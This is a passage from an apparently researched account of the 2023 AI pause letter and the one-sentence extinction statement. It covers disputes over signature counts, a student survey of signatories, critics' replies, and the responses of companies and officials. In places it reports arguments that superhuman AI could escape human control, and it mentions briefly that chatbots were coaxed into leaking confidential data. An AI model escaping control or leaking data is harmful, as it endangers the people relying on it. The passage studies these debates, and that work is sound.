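| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | more than 1,000 | Hendrix |
| At launch | 1,125 | The Decoder |
| 31 March 2023 | over 30,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| 1 April 2023 | about 1,800 | The Asia Business Daily |
| May 2023 | over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec |
| September 2023 | more than 30,000 | Future of Life Institute |
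| 23 February 2026 | 33,705 | Future of Life Institute |
| August 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute |

Most of the disagreement probably arises because some sources counted everyone who had signed and others counted only the names on display. The form kept collecting signatures while the displayed list was frozen, so around 1 April, 30,000 people could have signed while the page showed fewer than 2,000 names. The institute's FAQ claimed more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, which fits this explanation because those two groups alone add up to more than 3,300. The figure of 1,800 in the press may even be the number of chief executives, mistaken for the total.

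The figure of 50,000 is harder to defend. Struckman and Kupiec give no separate source for it, and it may be a raw count of submissions that included jokes and duplicates. In September the institute still claimed only "more than 30,000", though it had good reason to publish a larger number if it trusted one. The counter on the letter's page also fell by almost 1,900 between February and August 2026. The page gives no reason for the drop, but staff may have removed duplicates or the names of people who withdrew. "A little over 30,000" is the safest description of the total.

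In its September press release, the Future of Life Institute described the signatories as "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders". This was too generous, since anyone could fill in the form, and the newsletter's phrase, "concerned individuals", was more accurate. The chief executives and professors mentioned in the FAQ made up about one in nine of the signatures at the time, and the chief executives could include heads of two-person companies.

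### What early signatories told two students

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wanted to know why people had signed the letter. They emailed the first hundred signatories who had public addresses, plus nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, 143 messages in all. They asked each person for a 30-minute interview and offered two online questionnaires to anyone without the time. They received 37 contributions, a response rate of about a quarter, and interviewed 21 people. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, law professors and chief executives.

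Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had expected one. Some did not want what the letter asked for. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

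They signed to get somebody's attention. Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted to reach governments and said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. James Koppel, who worried most about human extinction, would do a lot to persuade one more person to take AI's risks seriously. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

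Their fears varied just as much. Most interviewees brought up job losses. Others described convincing falsehoods, users who grow attached to chatbots, better phishing emails, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya, who view disturbing material without psychological support. He and Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does well), objected on engineering grounds. Barto said that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge would not just build one and let the public try it. Few interviewees shared the letter's concern about the loss of human control. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger" first.

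They all agreed that AI companies were moving too fast and that the technology shouldn't be left entirely to the market. But their remedies ranged from limits on public access to the kind of regulation that governments apply to nuclear and biological weapons. Vardi, who rejected nearly every line of the letter, was among those who suggested weapons-style regulation, so he was willing to consider stricter controls than most of the letter's supporters.

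The questionnaires asked people to rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the appendix charts the answers to each. Respondents rated whether the letter reflected their own thoughts and whether its signatories were largely unified. The questionnaires also sensibly separated whether a moratorium was necessary from whether it would happen. The charts cover at most 37 people, so they can't support percentages for the whole list of signatories.

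The study has other weaknesses, several of which Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. It was a university course paper and was not peer reviewed. The respondents chose to reply, and MIT was overrepresented because the students sent extra emails there. Signatories who felt that the public had misunderstood them had more reason to reply, so the respondents may have agreed less with the letter's text than early signatories in general. The interviewees read and approved the students' accounts of them, which protects against misquotation but also lets people tidy up their views. The students make clear that one interviewee, the former Microsoft executive Yu-Ting Kuo, had not signed the letter.

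The timing is also a problem. According to the students' reference list, nearly all the conversations took place between 20 April and 8 May, after the companies had ignored the letter for weeks. Signatories who said then that they had never expected a pause may have been remembering selectively, as Tegmark may have been in September. The sample also came from the first signatories, many of whom the institute had invited. The tens of thousands who found the form through the news could have had quite different reasons for signing.

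In a Wired report on the study, quoted by MIT News, Will Knight wrote that "relatively few" of the people behind the letter feared a looming threat to humanity. This is a fair account of the respondents, but it overstates what is known about everyone else who signed. The study reliably shows that the signatories included serious researchers who rejected much of the text, but not how common they were.

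### What a signature tells a reader

A verified signature on the pause letter is good evidence that the signer wanted AI companies to slow down and was willing to say so publicly. It is poor evidence that they wanted this particular pause, and worse evidence that they feared for human survival. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, told the students that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that he had weighed it up and found the sentiment matched his own "on average".

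That is a reasonable way to decide whether to sign, but readers can't tell from a name alone what the signer believes. Marcus, for example, explained in a blog post that he disagreed with people who expected machines to improve themselves beyond human control in the near future, and that he was more worried about criminals and terrorists using "mediocre AI".

The list could therefore create common knowledge among researchers that many of their colleagues thought the race had become reckless. It could not do the same for the fear of extinction, because colleagues who saw Vardi's name could not tell that he didn't share the letter's main worry. Readers also could not tell from a signature what someone thought of the demand itself. Koppel believed nobody could safely develop a system more powerful than GPT-4, while Perilli told the students he did not want OpenAI, or any other company, to stop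 what it was doing.

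## How the press, critics, companies and officials received the pause letter

Most people heard of the pause letter from the news, which covered it heavily. According to one listener, BBC Radio 4 led its six o'clock bulletin with the letter on 29 March and put it second at ten o'clock, after King Charles's visit to Germany. Two days later the Future of Life Institute told its newsletter subscribers that the Financial Times, Wired, the New York Times "and a dozen others" had covered the letter extensively. The letter was still in the news on 2 May, when The Japan Times (2023) began an article explaining the dangers of AI with it.

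### Headlines about Musk, then about a quarrel

First-day headlines tended to put famous names before the demand. The headline on Kahn's Fortune report put Musk and Wozniak ahead of a "6-month ban on creating powerful A.I.", which was broader than what the signatories wanted, since labs could have kept building anything up to GPT-4's level. *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, a news story that the AI Now Institute, a research group, reposted, also put the names first. Kahn's article was more careful than its headline. He covered most of the governance measures and noted within hours that the drafters had defined neither the "power" of a system nor a way to verify a pause.

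By 31 March, coverage had turned to a dispute among experts. That day's articles included Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* and Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* said in its headline that the letter was "getting blasted by the very researchers it cites". Between them, the headlines mentioned Musk's involvement and the experts' objections, but not the harm AI was supposed to cause. "Musk-backed" was a fair description of the institute's funding. PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation gave it about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor.

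The articles themselves described the risks, usually by quoting the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity". Kahn spent more words on Musk's history with OpenAI than on loss of control. Brustein (2023), in the Bloomberg Businessweek article *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, went back to the institute's upbeat letter of 2015. According to the article's subtitle, even people who were "freaked out" disagreed about why.

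### The protest from the authors of "Stochastic Parrots"

The letter's first reference is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the harms of building ever larger language models. The paper contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru, who had co-led the company's AI ethics team. All four objected to the paper's association with the letter. Bender wrote on Twitter that the risks had "never been about 'too powerful A.I.'" but about concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the information and natural environments.

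The four published a joint reply through the DAIR Institute (2023), the research group Gebru founded after leaving Google. They agreed with some of the drafters' recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" encourages people to trust a chatbot's output as if somebody were behind it, and shifts responsibility from the companies that build these systems to the systems themselves. They traced such talk to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores people AI is already hurting.

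Their own list of harms included the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose training data and model architectures and to take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering chatbot output. They agreed with the letter that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI, but added that academics dependent on Silicon Valley money should not make them either.

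The four overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The drafters had asked about propaganda and proposed watermarks, which the four praised in their reply. But they were right that the letter contains nothing about workers or data theft. They also disagreed with the drafters partly over who gets to choose the future. The institute wanted society to have time to "adapt" to AI, and the four answered that people should not have to adapt to a future that a few companies had picked for profit.

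In its FAQ of the same day, the Future of Life Institute replied that present and future harms are "not mutually exclusive challenges". Its staff pointed to their support for the European Union's AI Act and for action by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against misleading claims about AI. To the charge of hype, they conceded they might be wrong about how soon AGI would arrive, but argued that the consequences would be profound if they were right. They also gave examples from existing systems, including a drug-design model that researchers had repurposed to find biochemical weapons.

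That reply shows that the staff cared about present harms, but it does not address the charge that a letter about digital minds uses up attention that other problems need. Mitchell made this charge to Reuters, saying that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, made the same complaint about regulation, which she thought officials should be enforcing "in the here and now". Nobody in the argument offered data on whether legislators have a fixed amount of attention. In the press, the letter seems to have brought its critics a larger audience. Reuters and Fox Business gave their protest its own headlines, and CSET told its readers on 6 April that two public letters framed the debate, the pause letter and the reply from Gebru and her colleagues.

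### Kapoor and Narayanan on the wrong risks

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, published a more detailed critique, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They agreed with the drafters that misinformation, the effect on jobs, and safety were among the main risks of AI, but argued that the letter described a speculative version of each and left out the real one.

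They argued that propagandists have more trouble getting misinformation in front of people than writing it. They worried more about ordinary users trusting a program built to produce plausible sentences. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. They also doubted that GPT-4's exam results revealed much about its usefulness in a job, and saw a more immediate danger in power shifting from workers to companies. Companies had trained image generators on pictures without paying or crediting the artists, and workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour.

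On safety, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan focused on security holes rather than loss of control. Users had already coaxed confidential details out of nearly every chatbot on the market. Attackers could use existing models to make an assistant connected to somebody's email leak personal data or spread a computer worm. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that pausing the next model would not fix these problems.

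Kapoor and Narayanan also attacked what they called the letter's containment mindset. Governments can try to contain nuclear weapons because the weapons are expensive and few people know how to build them, but language models were getting cheaper every month. A four-gigabyte model based on Meta's LLaMA, in the same class as GPT-3, ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. They recommended product safety and consumer protection law instead, with different rules for different uses.

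This is a strong argument against controlling small models, which the signatories had not proposed. The institute's staff answered that the pause applied only to frontier training runs by the largest developers, and a laptop that can run last generation's model cannot train the next one. The argument does count against a long pause, because as training gets cheaper, more people can reach any given level of capability.

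The two also claimed that making models larger was no longer the main source of improvement, and that progress now came from connecting models to other software. Sam Altman took a similar view in April. Musto (2023), in *OpenAI CEO says era of giant AI models is over*, quoted him as expecting the era of "giant, giant models" to end and models to improve "in other ways". If they were right, a limit on the size of training runs would have achieved little, though it would also have been only a small burden on the companies.

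Narayanan was less dismissive of the long-term worries than the newsletter's title suggests. In a tweet that Techdirt quoted, he called them valid but said that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms. What early signatories told Struckman and Kupiec does not support that accusation about motives, since many of them were mainly worried about present harms themselves.

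### The race objection

Other opponents objected less to the drafters' choice of risks than to the effects of a pause. Andrew Ng, who had compared fear of AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" on the first day. He pointed to new uses in education, healthcare and food, though schools and hospitals could have kept finding uses for GPT-4 during the pause. He also said that only governments could enforce a pause, and he thought government enforcement would be anti-competitive and set an awful precedent.

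A pause would also have hurt OpenAI more than other companies. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post whose writer accepted that the letter identified real risks, argued that a pause would freeze OpenAI's product and let competitors catch up, many of which employed people who had signed the letter. Some people in the AI safety community reached the same conclusion without suspecting anyone's motives. They reasoned that a company with a clear lead can slow down later, when systems become really dangerous, but that if it uses up its lead now, several companies will reach that stage together and none will dare to stop. Some also preferred OpenAI, which at least had a safety plan, to whoever might overtake it.

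The staff replied that nobody "wins" by launching an uncontrollable system, but this assumes that competitors agree about the danger, and they plainly did not. The staff also replied that six months was too short to catch up. That is doubtful for the companies just behind OpenAI, because a limit at GPT-4's level would have left them much room to keep advancing.

But the objection also assumed that OpenAI was about to train something bigger, which its supporters could not check in March. Altman said on 13 April that the company was not, and on 16 May he told a US Senate hearing that it had no plans to start on GPT-5 within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). If that was true, OpenAI would have lost much less of its lead during a pause than its defenders feared. The pause might have done more to hold back Google, since The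 Decoder expected Google's most powerful system, Gemini, later that year.

A related objection was that a pause would move effort from scaling to research. A company barred from training a larger model would have its researchers work on getting more out of the computing power it was allowed. To someone who thinks AGI depends mainly on new ideas, a pause would therefore be counterproductive, because it would speed up the work that matters most. One opponent who made this argument still granted that a pause might be useful practice for a later one, and did not blame the signatories.

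It is hard to say how much effort a pause would have moved from large training runs to the search for better algorithms. Labs were already paying people to look for better algorithms, and researchers often need a large training run to find out whether a new idea works at scale. The drafters wanted the labs to refocus on making existing systems safer but proposed nothing to make this happen.

### Yudkowsky's complaint that the letter asked for too little

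Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had signed the 2015 letter, refused to sign this one and gave his reasons in TIME on 29 March, the day the letter came out. TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page lists the article as "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough". He respected everyone who had signed and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he believed the drafters were "understating the seriousness of the situation".

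He thought the letter used the wrong threshold. It referred to "human-competitive" intelligence, while he was worried about what happens once AI becomes smarter than people. He argued that nobody knows how to make such a system care about human beings, and that one that does not care will use the world, including us, for its own ends. Engineers normally learn from failures, but he believed the first serious failure here would kill everyone, so they would have to succeed on the first critical try. The field had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and he thought solving safety could very reasonably take at least half as long. He expected that, under anything like current conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die".

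He therefore called for a worldwide, indefinite moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted states to shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and set a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

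Yudkowsky's mention of an airstrike got much of the attention. In notes added on 30 and 31 March, he denied calling for violence or a nuclear first strike. He wrote that he had described a treaty, that treaties rest on lawful force, and that honest people should admit this. This is a fair reading of his own text. He also wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt the policy.

If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, he is also right that a six-month pause would solve nothing, and the letter can be defended only as a first step. But his article does not establish the danger. He presents human extinction as the obvious outcome and supports this mostly with comparisons, such as a ten-year-old playing chess against a top computer program. These illustrate what losing to a superior intelligence would be like, but they give little reason to believe that today's methods lead to such an intelligence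 or that it would be hostile. Yudkowsky was franker than the letter, however, and his readers could easily tell what he feared and what he wanted done about it.

### What the companies said

On the day the letter came out, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not comment to Fortune. An Anthropic spokesperson made no commitments but told the magazine it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to safety, and referred it to an old blog post.

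Altman responded to the letter on 13 April, fifteen days after publication, when an interviewer asked him about it at an MIT event he joined by video. Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023) described this as one of his first responses. According to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023), he agreed with parts of the letter but said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He then corrected the drafters' mistaken claim that OpenAI was training GPT-5: "We are not and won't for some time." SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) reported his other remarks that OpenAI had waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, and that it was building things on top of GPT-4 that raised "all sorts of safety issues" the letter left out.

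Altman's answer was skilful, and parts of it were good. OpenAI had just announced plugins that let GPT-4 act on a user's behalf, a feature Kapoor and Narayanan were warning about and the pause would not have covered. But Altman did not say whether OpenAI would promise to hold back, or where he thought the pause was needed. A company that did not intend to train GPT-5 for some time could easily have made such a promise. It would also have given outsiders something to hold the company to, which a remark about current plans does not.

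### The letter from the AAAI presidents

Researchers who wanted neither to support a pause nor to argue about it could point to another letter that spring. Nineteen current, incoming and past presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, signed it, promising "a balanced perspective". They described AI's benefits in cancer screening and the study of protein structures, then raised concerns about errors, bias, privacy, criminal use and jobs. They asked governments to fund research on large models and to "insightfully regulate applications", and asked companies to share their models with universities. They did not mention the pause letter, a pause, or losing control of AI.

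Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was one of the nineteen people who signed the AAAI letter. Another was Bart Selman of Cornell University, who also signed the pause letter and comes third on the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories, just ahead of Musk. Selman could sign both without contradiction because nothing in the AAAI letter rules out a pause. His signing both also suggests how little the AAAI letter commits anyone to. Like the institute's 2015 letter, it is largely a request for more research, and it gave reporters much less to write about than the pause letter did.

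### What officials took from it

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, reacted first. On Thursday 30 March, CGTN (2023) reported, it called on governments to immediately carry out its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states had adopted in November 2021. The release, which the magazine Coordinates reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with the call by "over 1000 tech workers" for a pause. It then claims that the Recommendation "provides all the necessary safeguards", which, if true, would make a pause unnecessary. Fox News' *UN agency calls on governments to implement global ethical framework for AI* quoted Director-General Audrey Azoulay on the need for "stronger ethical rules". UNESCO thus shared the letter's general concern but did not take up its demand for a pause. The institute's staff wrote in their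 FAQ that UNESCO had "leveraged our letter", which is accurate, though UNESCO used it to promote its own policy.

The letter came up the same day at a White House briefing (The White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). Peter Doocy of Fox News told Jean-Pierre that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. He did not mention the pause. Jean-Pierre answered that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from October 2022, already addressed a number of the challenges in the letter, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way, a phrase she used at least five times. She said of the signatories, "We understand what their concerns are," but did not address their call for a pause.

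Doocy then read out Yudkowsky's line that literally everyone on Earth will die, and asked whether she agreed that this "does not sound good". She and the room laughed, and she remarked on his delivery. Krueger's account has her laughing when Doocy asked whether the worry was crazy, but the transcript places her laugh one question earlier. She answered that question by going back to the comprehensive process. Some reporters still treated the exchange as comedy, as in Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling*. In this room, Yudkowsky's extreme prediction turned a dull answer about regulation into a joke and did not make the letter look moderate.

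The most substantial response came from twelve Members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the AI Act. In their own letter, published on 17 April, they called for the act to include rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build other products. They also asked Biden and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to convene a global summit. According to Fox News, they rejected the pause letter's "more alarmist statements" but shared its core message, in their words "the need for significant political attention".

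The letter's core message was its call to stop training. The twelve EU lawmakers expressed the same worry in less alarmed terms, but called for a summit instead. Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation* reports that Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member who signed the lawmakers' statement, called the request for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but also a signal. The statement mentioned a pause only to say that powerful AI had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work", as quoted in The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight*. Some reports overstated the lawmakers' response. A short Reuters item by Khushi described them as "agreeing with" the letter and attributed the summit call to "the EU Parliament", although only twelve of its roughly 700 members had signed.

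The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit whose founder Marc Rotenberg had signed the letter, made the request closest to the letter's demand. In the week of publication, it asked the FTC to stop new releases of GPT, while the letter's drafters had not picked an agency. At the Senate hearing on 16 May, the six-month pause came up as a question about OpenAI's plans, which Altman could answer without accepting any limit.

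### Whether the demand helped

The demand for a six-month pause was good for publicity because it fit in a headline, unlike a call to "develop robust governance". The "pause" label also gave reporters a simple question to ask Altman. Because the demand was specific, Yudkowsky, Ng and people worried about OpenAI's lead were at least arguing about the same proposal.

The letter was also easy to criticize, mostly because it was too vague. Mitchell complained to Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and Altman based his whole reply on the letter's lack of nuance. A figure for training compute would have answered Altman's criticism, but not the race objection.

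The demand for a pause explains only part of the hostility. Gebru and her co-authors, like Kapoor and Narayanan, objected mainly to the letter's picture of AI, and would have objected to the phrase "digital minds" even if the letter had demanded nothing. The demand did lose the letter support from companies, which could hardly sign a call to stop their own work. Two months later, Fortune put Altman at the top of its account of who had signed the extinction statement, which did not call for a pause.

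Officials had the least trouble with the demand for a pause because they could leave it out of their responses. Those who responded in effect thanked the signatories for their concern and recommended a policy they already had or were writing. None argued that a pause was impractical or dangerous. A more precise demand might not have changed that, but it would have made it harder for Doocy to ask about the letter without mentioning the pause, and for Jean-Pierre to answer with a blueprint from the previous October.

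## How the one-sentence statement was worded, timed and signed

The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023, but the idea seems to have come from outside the organisation. Krueger, who was an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge that spring, told the Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" it. He made the same claim in his memoir and in Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, a 2026 interview. The center did not credit him at the time. Its press release quoted only Dan Hendrycks, and an older copy of its list of signatories has Krueger far down among the scientists, like any other signatory. The only evidence for his claim is his own word, but he has repeated it often enough that Hendrycks could easily have objected.

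Krueger told Mattila only that it was in 2023, "certainly after ChatGPT came out". Hendrycks recalled in the Cognitive Revolution interview *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks* that collecting the main signatures took "a month or so". That puts the first requests around the end of April, when the organisers could already see how the pause letter had fared. Krueger may have had the idea earlier. In his New Scientist essay on 20 April, he asked "why aren't more experts weighing in?", and a list of experts would have been a natural next step.

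Neither man calls the statement a reply to the pause letter in these accounts. There is a fairly good circumstantial case that it was one, because the organisers avoided nearly everything that had caused the Future of Life Institute trouble, including a vague demand, a mixture of harms and an unchecked list of names. But the two groups were not rivals, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, helped recruit signatories for the new text. The press treated the statement as a sequel. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) reported that experts had come together "again".

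Krueger had been thinking for years about how to word such texts. After the institute's first open letter in 2015, Yoshua Bengio, then one of his supervisors in Montreal, sent the research group an article criticising it. Krueger recounts in *Diary of a Doomer* that he replied with the opposite complaint, that the research document attached to the letter lacked urgency, "probably a deliberate move to gain wider support". The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio, who attributed such fears to reading too much science fiction. The institute had won broad support in 2015 by playing down the danger. For the one-sentence statement, Krueger and Hendrycks kept the danger in and cut almost everything else, and Bengio was the second signatory listed.

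### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* consists of a short preamble and one sentence. The sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and then places this risk "alongside" other "societal-scale risks", with pandemics and nuclear war as the two examples.

The statement uses the word "mitigating", which means making a risk smaller or less harmful. Someone who wants to ban advanced AI can support that, and so can someone who is building it and plans to add safeguards. If the organisers had written "eliminating", the heads of AI companies could hardly have signed, since the only sure way to eliminate the risk is not to build the technology.

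The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that the risk exists. Nobody who thinks it is zero can honestly sign, but people who put it at one in a thousand and people who put it at nine in ten both can. "From AI" is equally broad, covering both a system that escapes human control and terrorists who use one to design a germ. Krueger's April essay raised a third possibility, that many people might knowingly switch on a system with a 99 per cent chance of making them phenomenally rich and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Signatories did not have to believe in any particular one of these scenarios.

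"Extinction" is the only strong word in the sentence. A statement about "catastrophe" would have been easier to sign but also easier to ignore, because people already used that word for everything from job losses to election interference. The organisers were trying to make a taboo subject respectable, so they had to name it. Signatories could still overlook the word, and the security expert Bruce Schneier had second thoughts about it soon after signing.

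The drafters called for "a" global priority, but governments have dozens of priorities, and the signatories did not say what should give way to this one, how much money it deserved or who should act. "Global" at least suggests that no country can deal with the problem alone. Hendrycks said explicitly in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that reducing the risk "will require global action".

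"Alongside" is the most ambiguous word in the statement. It can mean that extinction from AI matters as much as nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list. Reporters preferred the first reading. In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) wrote that the signatories considered the risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. Roose can't be blamed for that, since the center's own headline was "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The center's staff also wrote in the press release that the coalition was "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems. A list of signatures can show only that many experts believe this, not that they are right. The staff had taken great care to keep the statement modest, but they promoted it with a bolder claim that nobody had signed.

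### Why pandemics and nuclear war

The statement compares AI to two dangers that governments already spend money on and negotiate about. Hendrycks used pandemics to illustrate the harm of preparing late, saying in the press release that they "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". He used nuclear war as an example of success, because countries had cooperated to make it less likely. He also said that people should be having the conversations nuclear scientists had "before the creation of the atomic bomb". The Future of Life Institute's March newsletter had instead cited the failed petition of 1945, when the bomb already existed.

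The comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war also soften the word "extinction", because either can be a global priority without threatening to kill everyone. Covid, for example, was a global priority. A reader could therefore agree that AI should be taken as seriously as Covid without considering whether it could cause human extinction. The term "societal-scale risks", which comes from the center's mission statement, has a similar effect because it sounds like a problem for a government department to manage.

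The comparison put some people off. According to *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023), an investigation for the Canadian news site The Logic, Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, thought it was manipulative to mention pandemics so soon after the deaths and restrictions of Covid, and he decided not to sign.

Climate change is the obvious omission from the statement's list of risks. Hendrycks did not explain it in the press release or in his remarks to Roose, but within days supporters on an online forum offered several sensible guesses. One was that many people would refuse to rank AI with climate change. Another was that the comparison would annoy both sides in the United States, because the left would see it as a slight to the climate and the right as proof that AI risk was equally political. A third commenter pointed out that nuclear weapons and dangerous germs, like advanced AI, are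 in fewer hands and could do their damage suddenly, whereas climate change is gradual and involves almost everybody. Some people who worked on the climate still signed, including the writer Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock.

### What the organisers left out, and why

The signatories gave no probability, date, cause or remedy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that they did not say what the risks were or how severe they thought them. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) explained that they left out such details because they do not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it.

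Demis Hassabis and Bengio both signed the statement, though they differed on a pause. Bengio had signed the pause letter. Hassabis had refused to, and later said that a moratorium would fail without China and could even make matters worse, because chips would keep improving and more people could build dangerous systems once it ended. If the statement had taken a position on a pause, one of them would not have signed. Hassabis thought hard even about the 22 words and would have liked another sentence about AI's benefits, but he signed because he wanted credible people to contradict the view that there was no risk at all. He also said that nobody knew the probability or the timescale, so he probably would not have signed a statement that gave a figure or a date.

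Hendrycks gave Roose two reasons for keeping the statement short. The organisers wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. They also "didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because such a menu "dilutes the message".

The first reason is convincing, but the second explains less than it seems to. Instead of listing 30 interventions or none, the organisers could have asked for one, such as an international agency, and kept the message clear. A week earlier, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had proposed such an agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, along with cooperation between the leading companies and more technical research. Altman also favoured government licences for the makers of the largest models. He was one of the most important signatories,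 but others would not necessarily have accepted his remedies. The main obstacle was disagreement among signatories, which even one intervention would have provoked.

In the preamble, the center's staff acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", a courtesy to people who worried about present harms. They said people can find it hard to speak up about the gravest of these risks. They intended the statement to "overcome this obstacle and open up discussion" and to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who took those risks seriously.

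The text suits these modest aims. Unlike the pause letter, the extinction statement let researchers be sure that colleagues who signed it had put their names to the word "extinction". They still could not tell whether those colleagues thought extinction likely or merely possible, but someone who has kept quiet for fear of ridicule mostly needs to know that she would not be alone in speaking up.

Hendrycks told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed "there only are a handful of doomers", though many had privately expressed concern to him. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. That description doesn't fit the most famous signatories. Altman had already spoken about the dangers in interviews that the pause letter cites, and Bengio and Stuart Russell had signed that letter. It may fit less prominent lab employees better, but the list of signatories doesn't show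 who had previously been silent.

### An illustrative calculation

Organisers like short texts partly because each added claim can reduce the number of people willing to sign. In an invented example, organisers invite 500 people to sign a text with five separate claims. Each claim is acceptable to 80 per cent of them, and accepting one makes a person neither more nor less likely to accept another. About 33 per cent (0.8 multiplied by itself five times) accept all five. If people sign only when they accept everything, the text gets about 164 signatures, while a text with just one of those claims gets 400.

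The result depends heavily on the opinions being independent, which they rarely are. The long text also gets 400 signatures if the same 100 people reject all five claims, but it gets none if a different 100 people reject each claim, because everybody then has one objection.

People also sign texts they partly reject, as early signatories of the pause letter told Struckman and Kupiec. If everyone in the example is willing to overlook one objection, the long text gets the 33 per cent who accept every claim plus the 41 per cent who reject exactly one. That is about 74 per cent, or 369 people, so the short text loses most of its advantage.

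However, some objections are harder to overlook than others. A professor who likes the general sentiment can put up with an overblown phrase about "digital minds", but a chief executive cannot treat a demand to stop the company's most important project as a minor flaw. For the people the pause letter had failed to attract, removing that demand mattered far more than making fewer claims.

The example also assumes that the claim in the short text is as easy to accept as the others, but a claim about extinction is harder to accept. Brena had signed the pause letter because he was worried about jobs and about companies taking people's data without consent. He told Brownell that the idea of AI wiping out humanity was not well founded in science, and that he felt "something was off about this one". In the example, if only 60 per cent of invitees would sign a sentence about extinction, the short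 text would get 300 signatures, fewer than the long one with its single tolerable flaw. The extinction statement was short and asked people to do very little, but it asked them to believe a stronger claim than the pause letter did.

### Asking people in the right order

The arithmetic also leaves out the fact that people look at who else has signed before they decide. Hendrycks built his recruiting around this. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the main barrier was "asking in a particular order". He had kept track of what people in the field thought, and had a sense of who would sign first, who would want to see two or three friends on the list, and who would want seven. He approached them in that order. He thought an email to everyone at once "would have completely failed".

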